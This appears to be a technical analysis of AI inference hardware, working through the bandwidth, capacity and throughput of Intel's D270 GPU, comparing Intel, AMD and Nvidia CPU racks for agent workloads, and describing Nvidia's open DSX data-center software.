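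A matrix engine is a systolic array, a chain of arithmetic units in which each stage adds its product to the result from the stage before. The chain has four stages in the B70 and 16 in the D270's newer architecture, Xe3P, so each D270 engine can do four times as many multiplications per clock cycle if it gets enough data. Xe3P also adds support for FP8 and FP4, and processes FP64, the 64-bit format common in scientific and financial computing, much faster.

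To supply the engines with data, Intel gave each core twice as much register space as in the previous generation and added a 32-megabyte cache that all the cores share. In *Crescent Island*, their Hot Chips slides, Mohan and Jiang (2026) call this cache a "bandwidth filter" because data that the engines use repeatedly does not have to come from memory each time. The cache can't much reduce memory reads for a large model's parameters, since 300 gigabytes of parameters is more than 9,000 times its size.

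Intel left the 3D graphics hardware out of the D270 but kept four video decoders and four encoders. Mohan and Jiang present these as useful for agents that work with images and video.

#### The memory

The D270 connects to its memory through 1,280 data lines, according to Killian. At 9.6 billion transfers per second on each line, the bandwidth would be:

1,280 ÷ 8 × 9.6 billion = 1,536 gigabytes per second

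This matches Intel's figure, so the memory probably runs at the same speed as that of Nvidia's Vera CPU and somewhat faster than Verano's. The width of the connection was a surprise, because a leak that TechSpot reported in June gave only 640 lines and 684 gigabytes per second, less than half the final bandwidth. A wide connection takes up a lot of space on the chip. HotHardware observed that the memory interface runs along three of the chip's four edges in the diagram Intel showed in August.

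The 160- and 480-gigabyte versions probably use the same 1,280-line memory connection. Twenty memory packages with 64 lines each would use every line, and would hold 160 gigabytes at 8 gigabytes per package or 480 at 24. If the connection is the same, Intel's card has the same bandwidth as its partners' larger cards, although Intel has not published separate figures.

LPDDR5X handles errors less well than ordinary server memory, a weakness Intel's GPU shares with AMD's Verano. Mohan and Jiang say the chip corrects errors without reducing capacity or bandwidth, searches the memory for faults in the background, and can stop using areas that fail. Intel has not published failure rates, so customers will only learn them by running many cards for months.

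### Why inference needs both capacity and bandwidth

Memory capacity limits how large a model can be and how many conversations fit alongside it, while memory bandwidth limits how fast the model runs. Some data takes up capacity without using bandwidth, such as an agent's key-value cache while the agent waits for a test run to finish. A model's parameters use both whenever the model generates a token.

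Take a 480-gigabyte card and a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for each token, with 300 billion parameters in FP8:

480 − 300 = 180 gigabytes left for context

300 gigabytes ÷ 1,500 gigabytes per second = 0.2 seconds to read the model once

1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 tokens per second

Five tokens per second is roughly four words per second, which is about as fast as a person reads but slow for an agent. At that speed, a 300-token command would take a minute to write, six times as long as the model time in the earlier estimate for coding agents. Actual speeds would be lower, because no GPU reaches its full bandwidth in practice.

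#### Serving many requests at once

Each time a GPU reads the parameters, it can use them for several requests, a technique called batching. With 32 requests, the card generates 32 tokens in about the time it would take to generate one. Each user still gets about five tokens per second, but the total rises to about 150.

The gain is slightly less than 32-fold because the card also has to read each request's cache. At 625 megabytes per request, as Park and colleagues measured, the 180 free gigabytes hold 288 caches. Reading those along with the model takes 0.32 seconds, so each request slows to 3.1 tokens per second, and the card writes 900 tokens per second in total. The arithmetic for 288 tokens would take about 0.13 seconds at 1.3 petaflops, so reading memory remains the limit even when the card is full. The card would probably hold fewer requests, since a model this large needs bigger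 caches.

#### Mixture-of-experts models

Most large open models are now mixture-of-experts models, which divide most of their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few experts for each token. Suppose the 300-billion-parameter model has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight of them, so about 20 billion parameters are active. The model still takes up 300 gigabytes, but the card reads only 20 gigabytes per token. This raises the limit for a single request from 5 tokens per second to about 73.

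Mohan and Jiang base much of their case for the chip on this trend. They calculate that from Llama 2 70B, a dense model from 2023, to Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters, the memory needed to hold a model grew 7.5-fold, while the amount read per token fell by a factor of 4.4. Intel could therefore choose memory with high capacity and moderate bandwidth.

The comparison in the slides seems to mix number formats, with two bytes per parameter for Llama 2 and one for Kimi K2. In the same format, the memory needed grew about 15-fold and the amount read per token fell by a factor of only 2.2. If so, the slides understate the growth in memory capacity needed and overstate the drop in bandwidth needed.

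Batching reduces that relief further, because different requests usually need different experts. If each token picked its eight experts at random, 32 requests would together use 87 percent of the experts, and the card would have to read most of the model at every step. The table shows the effect on a 480-gigabyte card, with 625 megabytes of cache per request.

| Requests at once | Dense model, tokens per second for each | Dense model, total | Mixture of experts, tokens per second for each | Mixture of experts, total |
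|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5 | 73 | 73 |
| 8 | 4.9 | 39 | 12 | 95 |
| 32 | 4.7 | 150 | 5.3 | 170 |
| 288 | 3.1 | 900 | 3.1 | 900 |

The mixture-of-experts model is almost 15 times as fast as the dense one for a single user, but only 13 percent faster with 32 users. Real requests on similar subjects tend to use the same experts, so the advantage should shrink more slowly than in the table, which assumes random selection. Even so, a 480-gigabyte card suits both a small team that wants quick answers from a large model and an operator with hundreds of background agents whose users do not mind waiting.

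#### Guessing several tokens ahead

Intel proposes speculative decoding to compensate for limited bandwidth. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model reads its parameters only once per pass, so it can produce several tokens per read, though it does extra arithmetic on the predictions it rejects.

In published results that Mohan and Jiang collected, mixture-of-experts models that checked eight guesses at a time gained 2.9 to 4.9 tokens per pass. Returns diminish quickly. In the slides' example, checking twice as many guesses doubled the arithmetic but yielded only 1.39 times as many tokens. The published results come from other hardware and don't include actual speeds.

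Eight guesses, like eight separate requests, may need different experts, so checking them can mean reading more of the model. In the example above, a single request would have to read about 122 gigabytes per pass instead of 20, and would run at 36 to 60 tokens per second, slower than the 73 it reaches without guessing. With 32 requests, the card already reads nearly the whole model, so the guesses add little extra reading, and each request could go from 5.3 tokens per second to between 14 and 23. Speculative decoding therefore helps most on a busy card. Neighbouring tokens often share experts, which would make a single request faster than estimated here, but the time needed to make the guesses would slow both cases.

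#### Reading the prompt

A model has to process its input before it writes anything. This stage, called prefill, depends much more on arithmetic than on bandwidth because the model can work on thousands of tokens at once. Intel optimized the chip for prefill, according to HotHardware. A model needs about two operations per active parameter for each token, so at 1.3 petaflops, one with 20 billion active parameters would take at least 3.1 seconds to process a 100,000-token conversation. The dense model would take 46 seconds.

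An agent should rarely have to wait that long if its cache is still in memory when the tool finishes. Extra capacity lets an operator keep more waiting agents' caches in memory.

#### Eight cards together

Eight partner cards would have 3.84 terabytes of memory and a combined bandwidth of 12 terabytes per second. If the dense model were split evenly across all eight and they worked on the same token, they could read the model in 25 milliseconds and generate up to 40 tokens per second.

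However, the cards would have to exchange intermediate results many times per token, and they communicate only over PCIe. A PCIe 5.0 slot with 16 lanes carries about 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, a twenty-fourth of the bandwidth between each card and its memory. An operator can cut this traffic by giving each card a different set of layers, so that a token passes from one card to the next. This lets the server handle more requests in total but doesn't speed up any single request.

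### Comparison with Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000

Martin expects the D-series to compete with the RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, an Nvidia card that is already on sale and also comes in an air-cooled version. Customers can configure it to draw up to 600 watts. On the published figures, it is faster in FP8, with 2 petaflops to Intel's 1.3, but slightly less efficient:

Intel: 1,300 teraflops ÷ 350 watts = 3.7 teraflops per watt

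Nvidia: 2,000 teraflops ÷ 600 watts = 3.3 teraflops per watt

#### Does either figure count sparsity?

Some GPUs can skip multiplications by zero. If at least two of every four parameters are zero, the hardware skips them and its rated speed doubles. Developers have to remove parameters from a model to get this pattern, which can make its answers worse, so most models in use gain nothing from it. Manufacturers still often quote the doubled speed.

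Intel's 1.3 petaflops almost certainly does not count sparsity. Intel did not specify this, but it follows from two other figures. ServerNews gives a peak of 10.2 teraflops in FP64, and according to Mohan and Jiang each of the 32 cores can do 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle in that format, or 128 operations:

10.2 trillion ÷ (32 × 128) = a clock speed of 2.49 gigahertz

The B70 reaches 367 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, according to Mujtaba (2026), in *Maxsun Intel Arc Pro B70 32G Graphics Card Hands On Impressions*, and runs at up to 2.8 gigahertz. With chains four times as long and the lower clock speed, the D270 should reach:

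367 × 4 × 2.49 ÷ 2.8 = 1,305 trillion operations per second

That is Intel's figure, with no doubling.

Nvidia's 2-petaflop figure for the RTX Pro 6000 probably includes sparsity, because the company usually quotes its RTX cards that way. Without sparsity, the card would deliver about 1 petaflop, and Intel's card would be faster.

| | Intel D-series | Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 Server Edition |
|---|---|---|
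| Memory | 160 GB, or up to 480 GB from partners | 96 GB |
| Bandwidth | 1.5 TB/s | About the same |
| FP8, as published | 1.3 petaflops | 2 petaflops |
| FP8, estimate without sparsity | 1.3 petaflops | 1 petaflop |
| FP4, as published | No figure | 4 petaflops |
| Maximum power | 350 W | 600 W |
| FP8 per watt, as published | 3.7 teraflops | 3.3 teraflops |
| FP8 per watt, estimate without sparsity | 3.7 teraflops | 1.7 teraflops |

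Martin counts FP4 as an advantage for Nvidia. Mohan and Jiang list FP4 among the formats the D-series supports, but Intel does not appear to have published its FP4 speed. If the D-series is no faster in FP4 than in FP8, Nvidia's card would be faster in FP4, at about 2 petaflops before sparsity. Efficiency is also hard to judge from maximum power, since Nvidia's card may lose little speed when customers set it to draw less power. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Crescent Island AI accelerator officially powers new GPU D-Series products* calls the 1.3 petaflops a theoretical peak target, so the final product's speed may differ.

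#### One large card or several small ones

The dense 300-gigabyte model fits on one partner card, two of Intel's own or four of Nvidia's. Every card has roughly the same bandwidth, so setups with more cards have a speed advantage.

| | One 480 GB Intel card | Two 160 GB Intel cards | Four RTX Pro 6000 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory left for caches | 180 GB | 20 GB | 84 GB |
| Combined bandwidth | 1.5 TB/s | 3 TB/s | 6 TB/s |
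| Highest speed for one request | 5 tokens/s | 10 tokens/s | 20 tokens/s |
| Maximum power | 350 W | 700 W | 2,400 W |

These speeds leave out communication between cards, which would slow the four Nvidia cards most. The single Intel card uses about a seventh of their power and holds more than twice as much cache, but generates a quarter as many tokens per second for each user. It would be the cheaper choice for work without a deadline if partners price it below several Nvidia cards. A buyer who cares most about speed might prefer AMD's 600-watt MI350P, the card in the all-in-one Helion, because it has 2.7 times the bandwidth of Intel's card.

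These cards are much slower than the GPUs in Nvidia's newest racks, which hold 72 Rubin GPUs each. Tom's Hardware puts the theoretical peak of one Rubin GPU at 17.5 petaflops, about 13 times the D-series figure. The D-series is more likely to sell to companies with existing server rooms. Eight cards draw up to 2.8 kilowatts, so even a 10-kilowatt rack has enough power for two eight-card servers.

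#### Intel's own benchmarks

In November, Intel published tests of financial calculations and seismic data processing in which a D270 beat the RTX Pro 6000 by a factor of up to 5.9, as Killian reported in *Intel Benchmarks Show 350W GPU D270 Beating NVIDIA’s RTX PRO 6000* (2026). The D270 had its largest lead in a simulation that estimates the price of a European stock option, which the holder can exercise only on its expiry date. It led by a factor of 1.92 for American options, which the holder can exercise at any time before they expire.

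Killian attributes the results to the D270's fast FP64 arithmetic and its larger memory, 160 gigabytes compared with 96. The results are of little use to someone who wants to run a language model, because language models work with 4-, 8- or 16-bit numbers rather than 64-bit ones. Intel does not seem to have published token speeds for any language model on the D270. A useful test would run the same open model in the same format on both cards, and measure power draw and tokens per second for one user and for many.

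### Intel's earlier accelerators

Intel has been trying to sell AI chips for a decade. It bought the start-up Nervana in 2016 and Habana Labs in 2019, then dropped Nervana's chips in favour of Habana's. Habana's main product was Gaudi, an accelerator for training and inference. Intel hoped for $500 million in Gaudi revenue in 2024, but in October of that year it told investors it would miss the target, partly because customers found the software hard to use.

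Intel also built the Max series of GPUs for supercomputers, and in 2022 it announced plans for their successors. According to the announcement, which TechPowerUp reposted, Rialto Bridge would arrive in 2024, and Falcon Shores would later combine GPU and x86 CPU cores in one package. Intel cancelled Rialto Bridge in 2023. It removed the CPU cores from Falcon Shores, then decided in early 2025 not to sell the chip. Its next planned GPU for whole racks was Jaguar Shores, but Intel had no news about it when it announced Crescent Island, according to CRN's *Intel Reveals 160-GB, Energy-Efficient Inference GPU As Part Of New Yearly Cadence* (2025).

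At that same summit, Intel was still promoting Gaudi 3. StorageReview's *Intel Targets AI inference at OCP 2025 with Crescent Island GPU* (2025) describes the reference design Intel presented for Gaudi 3 racks. Prospective buyers could see that Intel's next accelerator would use a different architecture and different software, so code tuned for Gaudi would not carry over.

That history is a reason for caution about the D-series, whatever its specifications. Customers expect to use accelerators for several years and need new software to run new AI models during that time. Intel has promised a new GPU every year, which will reassure them only if the next one runs the same software. Intel has also hedged by selling racks, announced in June (Intel, 2026), that use accelerators from the start-up SambaNova.

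### The software question

Developers write most AI software for Nvidia's GPUs first, using its programming platform CUDA. Buyers of other chips may have to wait for new models to work on them, or find that the models run well below the hardware's potential. HotHardware notes that software compatibility has been a concern for every company in this market except Nvidia.

Intel says customers will not need special software. The D-series will work with PyTorch, the most common programming framework for neural networks, and with vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models. Intel contributes its changes to these open-source projects instead of maintaining its own versions. It also promises to support important new models on the day they are released, and ServerNews gives Meta's Muse Glimmer as an example.

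The approach is more promising for inference than it was for training. A company that runs an open model through vLLM usually writes no GPU code of its own, and its applications send the same requests whichever chip runs the model. But someone still has to write fast kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, and rewrite them when a new model uses a new technique. If Intel's kernels used only half the available bandwidth, the card would generate half as many tokens as estimated above.

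The D-series has one advantage over Gaudi because it belongs to the same Xe family as Intel's Arc Pro workstation cards. Kernels written for those cards will run on it without rewriting, according to ServerNews. Developers can therefore start now on an Arc Pro B70 for under $1,000. But the B70 has no hardware support for FP8 or FP4, and its matrix engines are a quarter as deep as the D-series'. To get the full speed of a D270, developers will have to tune their kernels on one of the engineering samples or wait for the cards to go on sale.

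## How do Intel's and Nvidia's CPU racks compare with Helion?

Intel's racks hold the most CPU cores, more than 46,000, compared with up to 32,768 in AMD's Helion and 22,528 in Nvidia's Vera CPU rack. Based on published figures, they also use less power per core than Helion. But Intel's cores are smaller than AMD's and run one thread each instead of two. A rough estimate from the companies' figures suggests a full Helion would do about 40 percent more work than an Intel rack. Nobody appears to have tested the three racks against each other.

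### Intel's racks

At the summit, Intel showed racks from server makers such as Asus, Gigabyte and Supermicro. The racks use Intel's Xeon 6+ CPU, code-named Clearwater Forest, which has up to 288 efficiency cores. Intel designs these cores to be small and use little power. Other Xeon 6 chips have fewer, faster cores called performance cores.

Gibson (2026), in *Intel accelerates open infrastructure for agentic AI*, reports that some configurations exceed 46,000 cores at a total rack power of 133.45 kilowatts, and that many of the designs follow Open Rack v3. Intel does not appear to have published the number of chips, but the largest Xeon 6+ model suggests it:

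160 chips × 288 cores = 46,080 cores

That would be 80 servers with two chips each. The count is an inference, since 176 of the 264-core chips would also have more than 46,000 cores in total.

An earlier Intel design makes 160 chips more likely. In June, Intel announced a liquid-cooled rack with 36,864 cores in 32 units of mounting space, at about 100 kilowatts. That rack has 128 chips, or four per unit, according to *Intel and pals cram 36,864 CPU cores into a 100kW rack* (Mann, 2026). At the same density, 160 chips would take up 40 units, so the newer rack looks like the June design with a quarter more servers.

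Xeon 6+ chips went on sale in June, but Intel does not seem to have published prices or delivery dates for the racks. Foxconn also plans to build a CPU-only rack.

### Nvidia's Vera CPU rack

Nvidia lists 256 Vera CPUs in its rack, with 22,528 cores and 45,056 threads, and describes these specifications as preliminary. The rack has 48 units of mounting space and needs liquid cooling throughout. It can hold up to 400 terabytes of LPDDR5X memory, although Nvidia recommends 200.

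According to ServeTheHome, a hardware review site, each tray is one rack unit high and holds up to eight CPUs, and a full rack has 32 trays. The trays communicate over Ethernet because Vera's faster NVLink connection only reaches neighbouring chips. Separate BlueField-4 processors handle networking and security tasks that would otherwise use CPU cores.

Nvidia has not published the rack's power. Customers can set each CPU to between 250 and 450 watts, which gives a range for the CPUs alone:

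256 × 250 watts = 64 kilowatts

256 × 450 watts = 115 kilowatts

The network and the other processors would add to this.

Nvidia does not appear to have presented its CPU rack at the summit. It had announced the rack months before Intel's June design, and 凤凰网's *OCP峰会：英伟达开放Vera Rubin架构助力全球AI工厂* (2026) does not list it among Nvidia's summit announcements. The designs Nvidia contributed there were for Vera Rubin, which also has GPUs. In November, Nvidia announced a version of the Vera rack platform for scientific computing.

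### The three racks side by side

The table compares the largest CPU-only configuration of each rack. Intel's memory figure is based on an assumed 3 terabytes per chip, as in the June design, and Helion's is based on an assumed 256-gigabyte module on each of Venice's 16 memory channels.

| | Intel Xeon 6+ racks | AMD Helion, CPU-only | Nvidia Vera CPU rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs | 160 (inferred) | Up to 128 | 256 |
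| Cores | More than 46,000 | Up to 32,768 | 22,528 |
| Threads | More than 46,000 | Up to 65,536 | 45,056 |
| Maximum memory | About 480 TB (estimate) | About 512 TB (estimate) | 400 TB, with 200 TB recommended |
| Power | 133.45 kW | About 120 kW, unconfirmed | Not published |
| Cooling | Probably liquid at this density | Liquid, or air with fewer chips | Liquid |
| Cabinet | Open Rack v3 for many designs | Open Rack v3 | Nvidia MGX |
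| Availability | CPUs on sale, no rack dates published | Planned for November, no confirmed delivery | CPUs in customers' systems; Supermicro markets a rack |

*HPE reveals its next-generation Cray powerhouse* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a supercomputer rack with 81,920 cores, more than any of the racks compared here. That would be 320 Venice chips. In an October presentation, Intel still claimed the best core density per rack "at scale" for running agents' tools.

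The core density of AMD's racks also varies by cabinet. AMD's *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* (2026) lists more than 36,000 Venice cores for a liquid-cooled rack such as Dell's IR7000, which is more than Helion's maximum. The number of cores per rack therefore depends heavily on how much power and cooling the cabinet can provide. At Helion's estimated power per chip, HPE's rack would draw about 300 kilowatts.

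### Watts per core

A data center with a fixed electricity supply can run more cores if each one needs less power. The calculation divides the power of the whole rack by its cores:

Intel: 133,450 watts ÷ 46,080 cores = 2.9 watts per core

Helion: 120,000 watts ÷ 32,768 cores = 3.7 watts per core

One megawatt could power about 345,000 Intel cores or, if Helion's unconfirmed 120-kilowatt rating is right, about 273,000 AMD cores. On the same assumption, Helion would use less power per thread, at 1.8 watts compared with 2.9 for Intel.

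Nvidia's CPUs alone would need 2.8 to 5.1 watts per core, depending on their power setting. According to Mann, Arm is working on a 200-kilowatt liquid-cooled rack with 45,696 cores, which works out to 4.4 watts per core for the whole rack.

These figures also depend on the chip's settings. The 288-core Xeon 6+ can run at 450 or 330 watts, according to Kechichian in the Intel presentation *Data Center Business Strategy*. The lower setting reduces the clock speed with all cores busy from 2.8 to 2.4 gigahertz. If the rack's published power assumes 450 watts per chip, switching 160 chips to 330 watts would save about 19 kilowatts and reduce the rack's power to 2.5 watts per core.

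HardverFokusz.hu reports that Helion's 256-core chips come in 400-watt and 600-watt versions. If the 120-kilowatt rating assumes 600-watt chips, a rack of 400-watt chips would draw about 94 kilowatts, or 2.9 watts per core, the same as Intel's rack. The cores would also be slower, so low power per core may only mean that each core does less work.

### Why core counts mislead

#### Efficiency cores and threads

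AMD's and Nvidia's cores each run two threads, while Intel's efficiency cores run one. When a core runs two threads, one thread can use the arithmetic units while the other waits for data. The core does more work than it would with one thread, but less than two separate cores of the same kind would.

Intel's own tests allow a rough comparison. In March and April 2026, it compared the 288-core Xeon 6990E+ with AMD's EPYC 9965, the 192-core chip from the Turin generation. Kechichian reports that Intel's chip had 1.3 times the average performance per thread. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Intel gave no comparison of the whole chips. Multiplying by the number of threads gives an estimate:

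Xeon 6990E+: 288 threads × 1.3 = 374

EPYC 9965: 384 threads × 1.0 = 384

The two chips would do about the same amount of work. Intel's has 50 percent more cores, but each would do about 65 percent as much as an AMD core with both threads busy. The estimate may slightly favour AMD, because Intel ran the EPYC with one thread per core in a floating-point test.

Helion uses the newer Venice chip, which AMD says has 1.7 times the performance of Turin. If that refers to the largest models, the racks compare as follows, measured in EPYC 9965 chips:

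Intel rack: 160 × 0.97 = about 156

Helion: 128 × 1.7 = about 218

On this estimate, Helion has 29 percent fewer cores than the Intel rack but does 40 percent more work. It would also do about 55 percent more work per kilowatt if its power rating is correct. The estimate combines claims by two competitors that used different tests, so it could easily be wrong by 20 percent or more. Even so, Intel's extra cores clearly don't give it an equally large lead in computing power.

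#### Memory

The racks also differ in memory bandwidth. Each Xeon 6+ has 12 channels of DDR5 memory, with a total bandwidth of 768 gigabytes per second. When all 288 cores are busy, each core gets 2.7 gigabytes per second, compared with up to 6.25 for Venice and 13.6 for Vera. An Intel core would need at least 43 seconds to read the 115-gigabyte document collection from Raj and colleagues' tests, more than twice as long as a Venice core.

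The next table shows roughly how many containers fit into each rack, assuming 12 gigabytes of memory per container, as in the test described in *Beyond Energy*. Each container gets either 1.5 threads, as in that test, or a whole core, which is how Nvidia arrives at its figure of more than 22,500 environments per rack.

| Rack | Containers at 1.5 threads each | Containers at one core each |
|---|---|---|
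| Intel, 480 TB | 30,700 (threads run out) | 40,000 (memory runs out) |
| Helion, 512 TB | 42,700 (memory runs out) | 32,800 (cores run out) |
| Nvidia, 400 TB | 30,000 (threads run out) | 22,500 (cores run out) |
| Nvidia, 200 TB | 16,700 (memory runs out) | 16,700 (memory runs out) |

Helion leads with the first method and Intel's rack with the second, so AMD and Intel could each pick the method that favours its own rack. With the memory that Nvidia recommends, its rack holds only 16,700 containers of this size with either method.

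Hundreds of terabytes of memory are expensive, so operators will often buy less than the maximum. Intel proposes cutting the cost on its Xeon 6 chips by mixing ordinary memory with cheaper memory attached through the chip's expansion links. Eibschitz Segal reports in *Count the Work Done. Not Just the Cores* that, in a joint test with the software company SAP, this mix gave 96 percent of the performance at about 25 percent lower memory cost.

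### Counting agents instead of cores

Eibschitz Segal, who wrote the article for Intel, argues that customers should compare racks by "delivered agents". This is the number of agent workflows a rack can reliably complete at the required speed and quality, within set limits on power and cost.

Her main evidence is an analysis of 739 conversations with Claude Code. Processing and waiting on the CPU took less than 1 percent of the total time with a single request, but up to 15 percent with 32 at once. Most of the increase came from requests waiting for their turn. A faster core shortens each job, but a queue can still form when too many jobs arrive together. When agents run code, GPUs do useful work only an estimated 50 to 60 percent of the time, according to the same research.

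Intel proposes this formula:

delivered agents = theoretical agents × routing efficiency × resource balance × offload efficiency

Theoretical agents are the number of agents that the rack's cores, memory and bandwidth could support without waste. Routing efficiency measures how well the software distributes work among the servers. Resource balance accounts for losses from bottlenecks and queues. Offload efficiency accounts for the capacity an operator regains by moving jobs such as compression and encryption from the cores to special-purpose circuits.

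Suppose a rack could hold 40,000 agents in theory. If poor routing costs 10 percent, bottlenecks cost 20 percent and offloading recovers 5 percent, it delivers:

40,000 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.05 = 30,240 agents

The formula can help an engineer see where capacity goes, but its factors overlap. For example, better routing also shortens queues, which count under resource balance. A buyer needs only the final number, which a test can measure directly by adding agents until the rack becomes too slow.

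The proposed measure suits Intel, whose Xeon chips have built-in circuits for offloading and whose efficiency cores do less work than AMD's. It is still better than counting cores, if everyone states the workload and the time limit.

#### How the time limit changes the result

To see why the limit matters, suppose that a tool call takes 5 seconds when it has an EPYC 9965 core to itself, and that running a second thread raises the core's total output by 25 percent. Two calls sharing the core then take 8 seconds each. With Intel's 1.3-times advantage per thread, the same call takes about 6.2 seconds on a Xeon 6+ core. The table shows how many calls each chip can run at once without exceeding the limit.

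| Time limit | Xeon 6990E+ | EPYC 9965 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 seconds | 0 | 192 |
| 7 seconds | 288 | 192 |
| 10 seconds | 288 | 384 |

AMD's chip supports more calls when the limit is strict or loose, and Intel's supports more when the limit is in between. The 25 percent gain is an assumption, and real calls vary in length and share memory. Venice should be faster than the EPYC 9965, which would shift the results towards AMD.

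### Benchmarks from the companies

Intel has published one test that resembles part of an agent's work. It measured how many sandboxes (isolated environments, such as containers) a chip could create at once while keeping creation time to about 200 milliseconds. In the October presentation, the Xeon 6990E+ handled 313 simultaneous requests and the EPYC 9965 handled 246.

Intel's Xeon 6990P, which has only 128 performance cores, reached 277 in the same test, so it handled twice as many requests per core as the 288-core model. The test covers only the start of an agent's work, but Zheng and colleagues found that this was a substantial part of each run. Intel compared its chips with AMD's Turin, although AMD had launched Turin's successor, Venice, in July.

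In June, AMD published a calculation of how much work different CPUs would do in a 100-kilowatt rack. By this calculation, Venice would deliver 3.3 times the performance of Nvidia's Vera, the EPYC 9965 2.37 times, and Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P 1.46 times. AMD left out the Xeon 6+. The benchmarks cover databases, web servers, Java programs and general computing, all of which agents may use, but AMD acknowledges that they don't represent complete agent tasks.

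AMD's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. Venice has 2.9 times as many cores per chip as Vera, and AMD assumes that racks with the most power-hungry servers hold 71 percent as many servers as the Vera rack. If that applies to Venice, each of its 256 cores would have to do 60 percent more work than a Vera core. Yet AMD estimates in the same article that the 96-core Venice, whose cores are faster than those of the 256-core version, outperforms Vera by only 11 percent per core. AMD probably used different benchmarks for the two estimates.

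Nvidia claims nearly the opposite, saying that Vera is up to 1.8 times as fast as leading x86 CPUs at compiling code, running Python tools and analysing software. Nvidia doesn't name the x86 chip or say whether the comparison is per core or per chip. Supermicro repeats the figure in its marketing for the rack but adds no independent evidence. AMD and Nvidia could both be right, since Vera may finish a single job sooner while a rack of AMD chips finishes more jobs in total.

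According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az NVIDIA megosztja a Vera Rubin platformot* (2026), customers have also reported gains with Vera. Meta measured a doubling of performance, and the software company Redpanda measured a 3.5-fold gain in processing data streams. The article does not name the older CPUs in either comparison. If they were several years old, the results would be of little use in comparing Vera with Helion or the Xeon 6+.

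For agents, ServeTheHome recommends as many fast cores per chip and per rack as possible, and warns that slower cores may not be fast enough, even in large numbers. That advice favours Venice, but the site bases it on general reasoning about servers, not on a test of these racks.

### What a fair test would measure

A fair test would give all three racks the same recorded agent tasks and the same memory per container. The testers could replay the model's answers with fixed delays so that differences between GPUs don't affect the result. They would start each container from scratch, since startup takes much of a short task's running time, and add agents until more than 1 percent of tool calls missed the time limit. Averages would hide these slow calls, which can delay a whole task.

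The testers would repeat this with several time limits and with light, medium and heavy tools. They would measure power where electricity enters the rack, so that the total includes fans, pumps and power supplies. The results should include agents per kilowatt and per dollar as well as per rack, because a rack that draws twice as much power should run more agents.

Existing tests only do part of this. In July, the testing company Principled Technologies examined how many agents a Dell server could run as it kept the same two Intel CPUs and increased the number of GPUs from four to eight. That helps a customer choose GPUs, but a comparison of CPU racks would have to keep the model's speed constant and change the CPUs.

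Intel has promised to publish how many agents each rack can run on real tasks while 99 percent of requests meet a time limit. It has also promised to publish agents per watt, but its list of planned measurements does not include agents per dollar. Eibschitz Segal writes that every performance claim, including Intel's, should state the time limit and the number of simultaneous agents, but Intel's announcement of the 46,000-core racks gave neither.

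## What did Nvidia open at the summit?

Nvidia released four open-source programs for setting up and running AI data centers, and contributed designs for its Vera Rubin racks and compute trays to OCP. The designs help other manufacturers build equipment that fits the same racks, power supply and cooling. The chips, the NVLink connections between GPUs and the CUDA programming platform remain proprietary, and most of the new software is of little use without Nvidia hardware.

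### The DSX software

DSX is Nvidia's collection of designs and software for "AI factories", its name for large AI data centers. Nvidia launched it on 31 May (NVIDIA, 2026). Its open-source layer, DSX OS, is a set of separate programs that operators can combine, not an operating system like Linux. According to Mitchell, the four programs Nvidia added at the summit draw on its experience with its cloud service, DGX Cloud. Nvidia intends them for cloud providers and software companies whose customers share a data center.

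| Program | Purpose | Likely users | Licence | Nvidia hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Config Manager | Sets up and updates network switches | Network engineers | Open source, according to Nvidia | Needed, except in a simulation |
| Cluster Readiness Engine | Tests groups of GPU servers | Teams that build or rent out GPU clusters | Apache 2.0 | Needed |
| Rack Management Service | Controls power, firmware and switches in a rack | Data center operators | Open source, according to Nvidia | Needed, unless developers add support for other racks |
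| Cluster API Provider for Infra Controller | Turns physical servers into ready-to-use clusters | Cloud providers | Open source, according to Nvidia | Mostly needed |

The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell the code, even as part of a closed product. The term "open source" also covers licences with quite different conditions, so a company that wants to sell a modified version of any of the other three programs should first check the licence file in its repository.

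Config Manager manages the switches that connect the servers. A large site can have thousands of them, and one wrong setting can cut off part of the network. An engineer describes the intended network in a database, and the program generates the settings for each switch. A new switch fetches its settings over the network when it starts up. Nvidia's *Start Here* also lists checking cables, changing passwords and upgrading the switches' software among the program's functions. Engineers can review changes before they reach the equipment. Nvidia's *DSX Air Simulation User Guide* explains how to try the program on virtual switches that run Cumulus Linux, Nvidia's operating system for switches.

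The Rack Management Service gives an operator's other software a single way to control a whole rack or one component in it. According to NVIDIA, the service communicates with servers and power supplies through Redfish, an industry standard, but uses other interfaces for the NVLink switches. It does not install operating systems or decide which jobs run where. NVIDIA lists the older GB200 and GB300 racks as supported, and its glossary adds Vera Rubin. NVIDIA also offers a guide to adding other hardware, so developers could adapt the service to an AMD rack, but they would have to change several parts of the program and maintain that code.

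The Cluster API Provider connects Kubernetes, an open-source system for running containers on many machines, to an existing Nvidia program called Infra Controller. According to Nvidia's *Infra Controller*, the program identifies new servers, checks their firmware, keeps customers' networks apart and clears machines between customers. It also sets up DPUs, processors that handle networking and security for a server. Infra Controller has an Apache 2.0 licence, and Nvidia says version 2.1 includes a simulator for large-scale testing.

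Nvidia continued to add to DSX after the summit. In November it announced Kubernetes Engine, Kubernetes Recipes and Snapshot (Barkley, 2026, *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure*). The company says the first two won't replace mainstream versions of Kubernetes (Kerner, 2026, *Nvidia opens NVKE and NVKR to manage Kubernetes on GPU infrastructure*).

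In the same month, Nvidia donated OpenShell, a program for securing AI agents, to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, where the organizations that build it into their products will govern it. Nvidia does not appear to have given up control of the four summit programs. Outsiders can copy and change the Cluster Readiness Engine, for example, but Nvidia decides what goes into the official version.

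### Finding a faulty server with the Cluster Readiness Engine

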